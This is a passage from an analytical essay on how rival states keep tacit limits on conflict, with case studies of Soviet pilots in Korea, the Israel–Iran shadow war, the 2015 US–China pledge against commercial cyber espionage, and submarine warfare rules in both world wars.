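The leading example is Korea, where Soviet pilots fought American aircraft from November 1950 until the armistice of July 1953. They flew from bases across the Chinese border, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. In Seoul, American linguists monitored the Soviet air force's radio frequencies, as one of them recalled in *American Heritage*. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and that more than 150 aircraft were flying daily combat missions. H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*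 (2020) gives a later estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 personnel, including anti-aircraft crews. Yet the US government kept this secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

The United States knew that Russians were killing American airmen and could probably have proved it. In Carson's account, it stayed silent because the news would have strengthened politicians who wanted to hit back at the Soviet Union, and because the two governments might have misread each other's intentions. Because Moscow intervened in secret, American leaders could infer that it cared enough to fight but did not want an open confrontation.

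The Soviet Union had already broken one kind of restraint by joining the fighting in Korea, but secrecy helped to preserve a more important one, in that neither superpower attacked the other's territory. American commanders also kept the airfields in Manchuria off limits to their bombers.

Carson also studied the civil war in Spain and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Of sixteen interventions in the four wars, twelve fitted the theory. The reviewers in H-Diplo admired the book but proposed other explanations for some of the pattern. Dan Reiter pointed out that an intervention has to be fairly small to stay secret. China needed a huge army to save North Korea, and could not have hidden it. John Schuessler suspected that great powers fight in secret when they can accept losing. If so, moderate stakes may have kept these wars limited and also partly explain the secrecy. None of the four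 wars itself became a general war between the great powers, so they cannot show how often publicity would have caused one.

Soviet radar tracked American U-2 spy planes from 1956, but Moscow said little about them in public while it could not shoot one down. After it shot one down in May 1960, Khrushchev exposed the American cover story and Eisenhower accepted responsibility. *The Cyber Deterrence Dilemma* (Kravetz, 2025) cites the incident as evidence that exposed spying rarely leads to wider conflict. The incident did not lead to war, but it soured relations before the nuclear test moratorium collapsed.

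### The covert conflict between Israel and Iran

For many years Israel and Iran fought each other but stopped short of open war. Israel assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists and launched cyberattacks on Iranian facilities, and the two countries exchanged attacks at sea. Iran supported armed groups in Lebanon, Gaza, Syria, Iraq and Yemen. Each side seldom took responsibility for its attacks, according to The New York Times' *Israel's 'Shadow War' enters a new era of strife*. The clearest limit was that neither openly attacked the other's territory from its own.

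Both countries had the weapons to cross that line, but it is uncertain how far each held back because the other did. Israel also had reason to fear the rockets of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Iran had reason to fear the United States. So the limit rested partly on ordinary deterrence.

Iranian officials publicly blamed Israel for the killings, so Israel's silence did not hide its role. In *Shadow war no more*, Ali thinks the silence was meant to create an illusion of plausible deniability and some doubt about who was responsible. Israel sometimes wanted Iran to see through its silence. Cormac and Aldrich note that Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor could warn Iran only if Israel's denials were implausible.

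Israel gradually took less trouble to conceal its role. In 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed files that Israeli agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. The next year the departing head of the armed forces, Gadi Eisenkot, said that Israel had struck thousands of targets in Syria. *Iran and Israel dragged their shadow war out of the dark* (Epstein, 2024) quotes Jonathan Lord, a former Pentagon analyst, as saying that Israeli strikes had become "more public and less covert" as they brought tactical success. Restraint eroded as the attacks grew bolder, but both countries still observed the ban on openly attacking each other's territory.

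On 1 April 2024 an air strike hit an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus. Ali counts twelve dead, including seven officials from the Quds Force, which runs Iran's military operations abroad. Israel did not claim the attack, but few doubted that it was responsible. On 13 April Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack from Iranian soil. Two days later, Yahya (2024) published *The Israeli-Iranian Shadow War Is Over*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that Iran wanted to restore deterrence but had instead raised the prospect of further escalation.

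The two governments briefly returned to their old habits. On 19 April Israel struck near Isfahan without officially claiming responsibility, and Iranian officials played the attack down, much as Carson would expect. Neither side attacked again for the moment. But in July an explosion in Tehran killed the political leader of Hamas, and in September Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, and Israel openly bombed Iran on 26 October. An analysis from the Washington Institute describes both Iranian attacks that year as one-off actions, launched from a distance to keep the conflict limited.

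That limit lasted until 13 June 2025, when Israel began a twelve-day war by attacking Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* explains that Israel coordinated open air strikes with covert forces already inside Iran. Israel had long used secret operations as an alternative to open attack. Now these operations gave Israel a head start, much like breakout in Fearon's model, because Iran could not see how much Israel had prepared inside Iranian borders.

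A ceasefire began on 24 June and lasted until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States and Iran agreed to another ceasefire in April. AP (2026) reported that Israel and Iran traded fire in June for the first time since that ceasefire, but appeared to step back within hours. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

In November, Israel's Channel 12 reported that Netanyahu had wanted to carry out an operation in Iran before the Israeli elections. A security operative's mistake revealed the plan to the United States, which stopped it, according to International Business Times' *Netanyahu Sought to Conduct an Operation in Iran Before Israel's Elections* (2026). If so, Israel held back on that occasion because an ally pressured it, not because it expected Iran to hold back too.

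### How much did deniability matter?

Deniability probably weakened the restraint mainly by making it easier to put off a response. Iran had little difficulty identifying its attacker, so the restraint did not fail for lack of attribution. But because Israel rarely claimed its attacks, Iran could leave many of them without a direct response, and Israel could conclude that it was safe to go a little further. The ban on open attacks between the two countries stood out, as Schelling thought a tacit limit should, but no equally clear line separated killing a scientist from killing a general, or bombing a depot from bombing a diplomatic building. Israel could therefore escalate in small steps until one was too public for Iran to ignore.

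Deniability does not explain the timing, however, because Israel had been carrying out unacknowledged attacks for well over a decade. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and the wars that followed made Israel much less willing to tolerate Iran and its allies. By the end of 2024, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, so an open attack would be less dangerous for Israel. Iran was also adding to its stock of highly enriched uranium, which meant Israel might gain more by attacking Iran's nuclear sites.

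Worsening relations and a stronger temptation to attack therefore explain the open attacks of 2024 and 2025 better than deniability does. Deniability helps to explain how far the conflict had gone before then. This is a judgement, since neither government has opened the records that would show why it acted when it did.

### When secrecy steadies restraint

Keeping quiet makes most sense when both governments have something valuable to protect. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models two states, each with an intelligence officer and an executive. The more an officer does abroad, the more likely the other state's executive is to find out. That executive can let the spying continue or stop it, but stopping it ends both sides' spying and their normal relations. If the officers stay below a tacitly agreed threshold, the executives ignore them. States that gain more from the relationship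 find this arrangement easier to sustain, and may overlook the theft of trade secrets to protect their trade. The arrangement breaks down when an officer values the mission more than good relations.

The superpowers were rivals in 1951, but both badly wanted to avoid another world war. Israel and Iran had no trade or diplomatic ties to protect, and Israel regarded Iran's nuclear programme as a threat to its existence. Silence is unlikely to preserve restraint for long when one side thinks a wider conflict would be less dangerous than waiting.

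The rival must also be able to see where the covert activity stops. American intelligence could follow the Soviet pilots by radio and see that they were fighting over North Korea and not attacking American bases elsewhere. Iran could not see the full extent of Israel's preparations inside Iran. Secrecy is safer when it hides a limited act from the public than when it prevents the rival from seeing preparations for a larger attack.

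A victim that keeps quiet about an attack may still have to retaliate. Kravetz suggests that rivals tacitly accept limits on how they will respond to exposed espionage and sabotage. These limits can prevent escalation, but a state that expects only a mild response has less reason to stop its attacks. Private retaliation can deter further attacks without causing escalation if the attacker recognises it as a reply and the public does not learn of it.

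A government that often denies what it has done will also struggle to clear itself when it is falsely accused. Cormac and Aldrich describe rumours in occupied Iraq that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers and had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. A rival government that believes such rumours may retaliate for something that never happened.

Governments are also losing the power to decide what stays secret. The private research group Bellingcat apparently identified the Russian agents who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Winter-Levy notes that British officials reportedly learned of some of its findings only shortly before the public did. In Korea, Washington could ignore the Soviet pilots because few Americans outside the government knew about them. A government will find it much harder to keep quiet once its voters have seen the evidence.

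## The 2015 US–China understanding on commercial cyber espionage

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to help its own firms compete. The understanding was public but not legally binding, and it covered an act that victims often fail to notice. The two leaders announced it after a private company had published evidence that neither government could easily ignore.

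### Pressure before the summit

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years, but most of their evidence was secret. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "irresponsible and unprofessional". *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, argues that the publicity probably gave Washington more political support for confronting Beijing. But in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking documents about American surveillance, and China's state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance".

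Washington then turned to indictments and the threat of sanctions. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Nine days before the two governments announced their understanding, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

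The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) cites a 2013 commission that put American losses from intellectual property theft at $300 billion a year and blamed China for 50 to 80 per cent of them. That total includes counterfeiting and other theft as well as hacking, so it is a poor measure of losses from hacking alone.

### What the two presidents agreed

Under the central clause, published in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Intellectual property includes trade secrets and other confidential business information. To prove a breach, an accuser must therefore show that hackers stole such information, that a government conducted or knowingly supported the theft, and that the purpose was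 commercial.

The clause still allowed each government to hack the other's ministries and armed forces, or to hack a company for military secrets. In 2018, Christopher Bing of Reuters cited the hack of the US government's personnel office as a possible example of permitted spying. American officials had traced that hack, which exposed the data of more than 20 million people, to China. The clause also did not cover sabotage.

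China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same wording on hacking. Its list of outcomes also contains a broader but weaker principle, that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property by any means for commercial advantage. It adds that states and companies should not illegally exploit "technology and commercial advantages". Beijing could use that sentence against American technology companies.

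The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to set up a hotline. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. The text gave neither side inspection rights and set no penalty for a breach. The system depended on the accused government to investigate hackers on its own territory.

In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions for both past and future hacking. According to Obama, Xi had said that with 1.3 billion people he could not guarantee everyone's behaviour on Chinese soil. This was a reasonable point about crime, but it also gave Beijing a ready excuse if investigators traced an attack to China.

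Obama also said that the United States did not hack for commercial gain. If that was true, the United States was only promising to continue its existing policy. China had little reason to fear that American hackers would start stealing designs to help American firms, so the threat of retaliation in kind was weak. China's restraint depended mainly on the risk of sanctions and worse relations, which makes this a less pure case of mutual restraint than the nuclear test moratorium.

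China made a similar deal with Britain in October 2015, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In November the G20, whose members include Russia and Brazil, accepted the same norm against commercial cyber espionage. China later made declarations with Germany and Australia too. More governments could now object to a breach, but these agreements did not make breaches easier to detect.

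### Fewer detected intrusions

In June 2016 FireEye published the most detailed public count of intrusions from before and after the deal. It examined activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It drew on its investigations for hacked companies, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products. It counted an intrusion only if someone had entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 intrusions, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories, including China.

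Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the overall fall at 90 per cent in two years. But it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents reached their understanding. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that someone in China had arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, Beijing could reduce at least some of the hacking when it wanted to.

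Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. It described ten sets of intrusions, whose targets included semiconductor firms, a healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. FireEye did not report seeing technical or business files leave a company's network in any of them, but in several cases the hackers had stolen passwords or packed up files as if to remove them. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that FireEye still saw break-ins but not "data theft at such a volume as before".

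Other hackers turned to countries closer to China. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters that, since late 2015, groups using Chinese-language tools had attacked Russian government agencies and technology firms, and targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to have switched from American energy companies to governments and diplomats in Russia and other former Soviet republics. CFR cites a Kaspersky finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Hacking seems to have shifted from America to these countries, although Kaspersky had many Russian customers and would notice attacks in Russia more readily than attacks in America.

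### Less spying or quieter spying?

A count of detected intrusions depends on how many there were and on how many investigators found. FireEye had no way to measure those separately. Suppose that hackers break into 100 American companies in a year and investigators find 40 of the intrusions. With invented numbers, a 90 per cent fall in detections could come about in any of these ways:

| | Intrusions | Share detected | Intrusions detected |
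|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less spying | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Quieter spying | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Some of both | 40 | 10% | 4 |

The latest months in any count of intrusions are also incomplete, because investigators often discover an intrusion long after it begins. FireEye described hackers who entered a software company's network in 2012 and returned in 2014 and 2016. A security company's view of intrusions also changes as it gains and loses customers, and the groups it watches can notice that they have been exposed. In late 2014, one group replaced many of its tools after a published report described one of them.

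Investigators could still detect similar groups attacking Russia, which is some evidence that the hackers had not merely become stealthier. But the hackers may have taken less care in Russia, or different teams may have carried out those attacks.

Even with poor detection, Washington could be almost certain that intrusions were continuing if the campaign was large. If each of 100 intrusions has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, investigators have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would be much harder to tell whether the campaign had shrunk by nine-tenths or hardly at all, which matters to a government prepared to tolerate some cheating.

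Investigators must also work out why the hackers wanted the data. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which has military, security and economic uses. The 2015 clause permits stealing it for a missile but not for a Chinese manufacturer. The two thefts can look the same from inside the victim's network, so an investigator would have to follow the data to whoever used it to tell them apart.

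### The return of commercial hacking

CFR reports that in November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three Chinese nationals employed by a security company called Boyusec. Prosecutors accused them of hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning equipment, for commercial advantage and private gain. They dated the theft from Trimble to the months after the 2015 announcement, which made it a possible breach of the understanding. But they did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the hackers, although private researchers had linked Boyusec to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS). The charges alone did not establish a breach, because that required proof that a government had knowingly supported the theft.

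In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese cyber espionage against US companies "persists and continues to evolve". The finding came from the investigation that led to American tariffs, so the office had a reason to stress bad behaviour. The State Department cited the finding soon afterwards but did not declare the understanding broken, telling Inside Cybersecurity that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence.

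Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, went further on 8 November 2018. Asked if China was violating the agreement, he said, "We think they are." He added that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, but that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. The next day Hua Chunying, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said the accusation had no factual basis.

Joyce's two statements are compatible if China had cut its hacking sharply and then let some of it return. MeriTalk reported that he told the same conference he did not know "that a switch was flipped", and C4ISRNET (2018) quotes him as saying that behaviour had eroded "over the past year". An NSA official may know more than a security company, because the agency can spy on the hackers as well as examine their victims, but Joyce gave no figures that outsiders could check.

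ASPI looked for breaches in the United States, Germany and Australia, all of which had received the promise. With American and German researchers, it examined published material and interviewed senior officials in each country. It concluded that China had clearly or probably broken the promise in all three. The American evidence is the strongest. In Germany, an industry association found in 2017 that espionage affected 53 per cent of companies, but its survey did not count Chinese espionage separately. The costliest Australian example, an attack reportedly on the mining company Rio Tinto, became public in 2012, before Australia had any understanding with China. Another Australian target was a university. In its annual reports, Australia's security service had warned of commercial spying without naming China.

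*Careful what you wish for*, an earlier ASPI analysis, is more cautious about the American case. It finds fairly little evidence of intrusions that obviously break the exact terms of the 2015 deal. The two judgements differ partly because the earlier one is based on the wording of the promise and the later one on its purpose. A government can steal much of what its companies want and still have a defence under almost every part of the clause.

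Later counts show more hacking but are no more useful for identifying breaches of the understanding. ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* reports about 40 publicly recorded state cyber-espionage operations between 2014 and 2016, and hundreds since then. It describes a temporary dip after the G20 promise, followed by a threefold increase between 2017 and 2022. But the figures cover every state, and many of the operations were not commercial. Some of the increase may also reflect more investigators and a greater willingness to publish.

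By November 2023, a European database listed 240 attacks attributed to China and 158 attributed to Russia, according to MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China. Of the Chinese attacks, 78 per cent aimed to steal data. MERICS used only cases that several security firms or a democratic government had attributed, which makes the attributions more reliable but leaves out attacks whose origin is uncertain. Attacks also vary widely in size. The 2021 hack of Microsoft Exchange email servers, for example, hit an estimated 250,000 targets. CFR argues that harm to American economic interests is a better measure than the number of attacks. This is sensible, but harm is even harder to measure, since a stolen design may take years to affect a market.

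### After 2018

The understanding has no clear end date. In October 2017, under President Trump, the two governments said they would continue to carry out the 2015 consensus. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, this time alleging links to the MSS, and a senior official said their activity violated China's promise. Neither government appears to have formally renounced the understanding since, but the United States has come to rely on tariffs, export controls and prosecutions instead of the procedures agreed in 2015. In a 2024 review, USTR, the US trade office, credited the tariffs with pushing China to take some steps against forced technology transfer, but judged that China had "even become more aggressive", particularly in cyber theft.

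China makes the same accusation against the United States. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre said that it had dealt with two American cyberattacks meant to steal trade secrets from Chinese technology organisations. Even if this is true, the attacks did not necessarily breach the understanding, because the understanding's wording allows Washington, like Beijing, to say that it wanted the information for national security.

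Disputes over artificial intelligence fit the 2015 clause even less well. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers, so it does not have to break into the first company's network or obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

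A model's owner would struggle to call this copying a breach of the understanding. The copier gets answers that the owner supplies to customers, so the owner would have to argue that breaking its terms of service amounts to theft. It would also have to show that the Chinese government knew of the copying and supported it. The commercial purpose is easier to show than in most hacking cases, because the copier sells a competing product.

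Stealing a model's weights by hacking would come much closer to what the clause prohibits. The weights are a trade secret, and taking them from a company's computers is plainly cyber-enabled theft. But a government that did so could still claim a military purpose, because the same model can help write commercial software or find weaknesses in an enemy's network. The line between commercial and security espionage was already difficult to draw for navigation software, and it may be impossible to draw for a general-purpose model.

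The model's owner can see the questions customers send, a record that many hacked companies lack. It still has to distinguish copying from heavy ordinary use and find out who is behind accounts opened under false names. American companies may therefore detect a lot of distillation without giving Washington enough evidence to hold Beijing responsible.

### Explanations and dates

The understanding cannot have caused a fall that began in mid-2014. American pressure could have, since the first indictments came that May, and so could changes inside China. In ASPI's account, the American scholar Adam Segal points out that many military hackers also used the army's equipment to steal for private clients after work, and that Xi's campaign against corruption made this dangerous. The campaign had begun by early 2013. FireEye's data also show falls in other countries before they had received any promise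 from China, which fits a change inside China. This evidence is weak, because the 80 intrusions were spread over 25 places.

Military reform explains the later period better than it explains the initial fall in detected intrusions. Chinese hacking units had been scattered across the army, with one department managing at least twelve operational bureaus. In December 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force to combine cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Segal writes that the army's hackers were in effect told to concentrate on military goals and give up industrial espionage. Detected intrusions had already been falling for about eighteen months when the force was created, though preparations for the reform may have affected the hackers earlier.

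Responsibility for commercial spying then moved to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers reportedly conceal their work better than the army's. This account fits both the fall in detected attacks and the return of more careful ones from 2017. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore have been a transfer of work from army hackers to others who were harder to catch. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much work moved, or whether leaders made the change to evade the promise.

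Ambiguous wording helps explain why the return of hacking met so little resistance, but not why it happened when it did, because the wording never changed. *Careful what you wish for* suggests that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged Beijing to use hackers whose links to the state it could deny. FireEye found that the 72 groups probably ranged from government units and contractors to patriotic hackers and criminals. SWP (2025), a German research institute, likewise says China uses state programmes to draw on hacking talent outside the government. An American official might be certain that an attack came from China but unable to prove that Beijing had ordered it.

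The punishments were also modest. Before the summit, Obama had threatened sanctions that could have hurt Chinese companies. Later, the United States more often charged people it could arrest only if they travelled abroad. In ASPI's judgement, China appeared to have concluded that better techniques and more focused hacking had reduced Western frustration to a level governments would tolerate. If so, the promise not to steal commercial secrets had in practice become a limit on how much to steal, which is harder to keep.

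The trade war gave China less reason to keep the 2015 deal. Ross Rustici of the security firm Cybereason told C4ISRNET that China had accepted the deal for fear of sanctions and tariffs. Its companies then faced tariffs anyway. In the earlier models, too, punishment deters only if cheating makes it more likely. But the United States did not impose the main tariffs until July 2018, after its trade office had reported continued hacking and after the period in which Joyce saw China's restraint begin to erode. Chinese officials may have expected tariffs earlier, since Trump had threatened them during the 2016 campaign. The trade war probably sped up the erosion but is unlikely to have started it.

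The trade war also makes it hard to separate the effects of hidden breaches from those of worsening relations. The two countries were openly at odds over tariffs, technology and the South China Sea, as the rival explanation predicts. But alleged hacking was one of the American reasons for the tariffs, so it helped cause the worsening relations that might explain the hacking.

This case gives moderate support to deniability as a cause of collapse, and less to the other two causes. Investigators could usually connect attacks to China easily, but they had much more trouble proving that the government knew and that its purpose was commercial, both of which the clause required. Poor observability made the fall in hacking impossible to measure and may have hidden a move to quieter hackers, but Washington still learned that hacking continued. There is hardly any support for new technology as the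 cause, because no technical change around 2017 clearly made stolen business secrets more valuable.

To whatever extent China held back, it did so chiefly because it feared punishment by the United States, which said it did not practise commercial hacking at all and so, by its own account, gave up nothing. This limits the finding about deniability. The erosion of the understanding is better evidence of how a threat deters less when a breach is hard to prove than of how restraint collapses when both rivals are giving up something they want.

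## How new technology changes what a breach is worth

New technology has undermined some restraints and strengthened a few others, though it had little to do with the erosion of the 2015 understanding. Its effect depends on which term it changes in the earlier formula for restraint, d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R). Here R, P and T are the yearly payoffs from mutual restraint, open rivalry and a breach, q is the chance of detection, and d is the weight a state gives to the future.

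### Four effects

An invention that makes a breach more damaging to the victim raises the temptation, T, as nerve agents did for Germany. Technology can also reduce the cost of punishment to the offender. Shelters and fighter defences, for example, limit the harm a country suffers in reprisal for bombing its enemy. This raises the country's P, so it loses less when restraint ends. With R = 3 and d = 0.9, as before, the two changes have these effects:

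| Change | T | P | Lowest q that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Punishment costs the offender less | 5 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Greater temptation | 10 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 0.78 |

Either change alone leaves restraint fairly easy to sustain in this example. Together they require the rival to detect almost four breaches in five.

Other inventions change q itself. Better sensors raise it, and smaller or more efficient equipment lowers it. More efficient AI training methods, for instance, would leave a rival fewer chips to look for.

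Technology can also create an act that the old restraint did not cover. The rival may see the act clearly and still not treat it as a breach. Since q counts only evidence that a rival would act on, it is close to zero for the new act until the two sides extend their rule to cover it. Submarines raised a similar difficulty, because the rules on attacking merchant ships legally applied to them but were designed for a different kind of warship.

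### Submarines and the rules of capture

In 1914 a warship was allowed to stop and search an enemy merchant ship. According to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* (2023), it could capture or sink the ship only after finding contraband (roughly, goods of military use) and providing for the crew. The captors could take the crew aboard, put them into lifeboats near land, or send some of their own men to sail the ship to a friendly port.

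A cruiser could stop and inspect a merchant ship fairly safely because it had armour and heavy guns. A submarine depended on staying hidden. 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016) notes that a submarine normally had no men to spare for a captured ship and no room for prisoners. Once it surfaced to inspect a ship, the merchant crew could ram it or, if they had a gun, sink it.

Britain made the rules more dangerous for German submarines to follow. It armed merchant ships, and even a light gun could outmatch an early submarine. British ships also flew neutral flags (1914-1918-online). The navy sent out "Q-ships", armed vessels disguised as harmless merchant ships. When a submarine approached to inspect one, the crew lowered the neutral flag, raised the British one and opened fire from hidden guns (Gay 2026, *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*).

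Britain had good reason to protect its ships, but these measures lowered R, Germany's payoff from keeping to the rules, and so gave German captains a stronger reason to attack without warning. A fall in R weakens restraint because it increases the gain from a breach, T − R, and reduces what a state stands to lose later, R − P. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T stays at 5 and P at 1, the required q triples from 0.11 to 0.33.

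Q-ships cannot explain how the campaign began, however, because none had sunk a submarine by 4 February 1915, when Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. Germany threatened to destroy enemy merchant ships there and warned neutrals of the danger. 1914-1918-online describes this as a response to the British blockade and to Britain's own declaration that the North Sea was a war zone. German leaders thought Britain had already broken the law by interfering with neutral trade, and saw no reason why Germany alone should obey it.

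In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. That attack and later ones on the *Arabic* and the *Sussex* caused a series of crises with the United States. Germany repeatedly backed down and then loosened its restrictions again. In February 1916, by Carlson's account for Warfare History Network, the Kaiser chose a compromise that let submarines attack any Allied ship except passenger ships without warning in the war zone, but required them to follow the rules with unarmed ships elsewhere. After the *Sussex* attack in March, President Wilson threatened to break off relations, and in May Germany promised to observe the rules everywhere.

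Britain could do little to punish Germany in kind because the British blockade had already stopped most German trade by sea, so the threat that restrained Germany came from a neutral country. Germany also could not hope to hide what it was doing, since sinkings left survivors and angered governments. Restraint should therefore have held if it had depended on detection alone.

### The decision of January 1917

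The German navy argued that the rules were preventing it from winning the war. Admiral Scheer's memoir, reproduced by War Times Journal, gives an estimate from early 1916 that shipping losses could reach 480,000 tons a month around Britain, 125,000 in the Mediterranean and 26,640 from mines, or nearly 3.8 million tons in six months. The Mediterranean figure was based on sinkings in the second half of 1915 and assumed that traffic would not fall much.

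In December 1916 the chief of the German naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, promised that submarines would sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month. His memorandum, published in translation by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, predicted that "England will be forced to sue for peace within five months". He insisted that this would happen only if submarines could attack without restriction, and that permission to attack all armed ships would not be enough. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, a history of the campaign, describes this as success guaranteed by "slide-rule calculations".

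German leaders knew that an unrestricted submarine campaign might bring the United States into the war, but if Britain gave in within five months, American troops would arrive too late to matter. The navy was proposing a breakout, a breach that would win the war before the punishment took effect, and Holtzendorff treated its success as almost certain. The army had no better plan after the battles of 1916. The Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January 1917 despite the civilian government's doubts, and it began on 1 February.

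In the last three months of 1916, submarines had sunk a little over 300,000 tons a month, mostly while observing the rules. They sank about 520,000 tons in February 1917 and more than 850,000 in April. The navy was right about how much shipping it could sink, at least for several months, but wrong about what the losses would do to Britain, which rationed some goods and began to sail merchant ships in protected convoys. By September the monthly total had dropped to about 350,000 tons. The United States had entered the war on 6 April.

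Submarines made the breach possible, but technology does not fully explain its timing. Germany's submarines in January 1917 were not fundamentally different from those of May 1916. But its fleet had grown from 28 at the start of the war, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Submarine Campaigns*, to more than a hundred ready for service by February 1917. Germany's prospects on land had also worsened, and Gay writes that an endless war could have meant slow death by attrition. A government that expects to lose slowly gains less from restraint, which makes a gamble more attractive.

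The formula must also use the values that decision-makers believed were correct, which may have been wrong. In this case, the estimate of T came from the service that wanted to carry out the breach.

### The same weapons in different hands

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) looked for that kind of influence in the next war. He compared how Britain and Germany handled submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas, all of which governments had condemned between the wars. Both countries wanted to avoid all three at first, though both thought they had military value. Because the cases come from a single war, differences in the stakes cannot easily explain the results.

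Legro asked why some accidents and apparent breaches led to escalation when others did not. He thought the reason was organisational culture, meaning a military service's shared beliefs about the best way to fight, which he identified from doctrine, plans, correspondence and memoirs. A service that liked a form of warfare would treat an enemy's accident as a reason to use it, while a service that disliked it would look for reasons to let the matter drop.

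| Act | Service and its preferred way of fighting | Incident | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attack | German submarine force: attacks on trade | A submarine mistook the liner *Athenia* for a warship, September 1939 | Largely unrestricted attacks on British shipping by October |
| Submarine attack | British navy: battle between warships | The submarine *Salmon* met the liner *Bremen*, December 1939 | *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop |
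| Bombing | British air force: bombing the enemy's homeland | German bombers hit London by mistake, August 1940 | About 100 bombers sent to Berlin |
| Bombing | German air force: support for the army | British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, May 1940 | No immediate retaliation |
| Gas | German army: fast movement | Polish troops used mustard gas at a bridge, September 1939 | The army assumed that Polish commanders had not ordered it |
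| Gas | British army: traditional methods, with little interest in gas | Reports that Japan was using gas in China, 1942 | The army chose to ignore them |

The two submarine encounters show the contrast best. Hitler wanted to avoid provoking Britain and the United States, and his captains had strict orders to follow the rules. But Fritz-Julius Lemp torpedoed the *Athenia* on the first day of Britain's war, killing 112 people. He falsely claimed the ship was zigzagging without lights. Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews to be aggressive, was the only senior commander to suspect a German submarine was responsible. The British captain who met the *Bremen* followed the rules even though the liner was carrying troops and was a legitimate target. A German aircraft then drove his submarine away.

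Legro tested culture against three other explanations. The first was friction, the confusion and bad luck of war. The second was a conventional theory of organisations, which predicts that armed forces will use whatever they have prepared. The third, the security dilemma, comes closest to a technological explanation because it predicts escalation when a weapon favours whoever strikes first. Gas works best by surprise, so this theory predicts that both sides would rush to use it. Neither did, but they escalated in submarine warfare and bombing, where striking first brought less advantage.

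In Legro's summary, culture correctly predicts all seven episodes he scored. The conventional organisational theory gets three right. Friction and the security dilemma each get two right, with one prediction unclear. Seven is a small number, and one of the episodes hardly tests the theory because it was the accidental sinking of one British submarine by another, which broke no rule of restraint. Legro also decided what each service believed and what each theory predicted, so his judgements affect the score.

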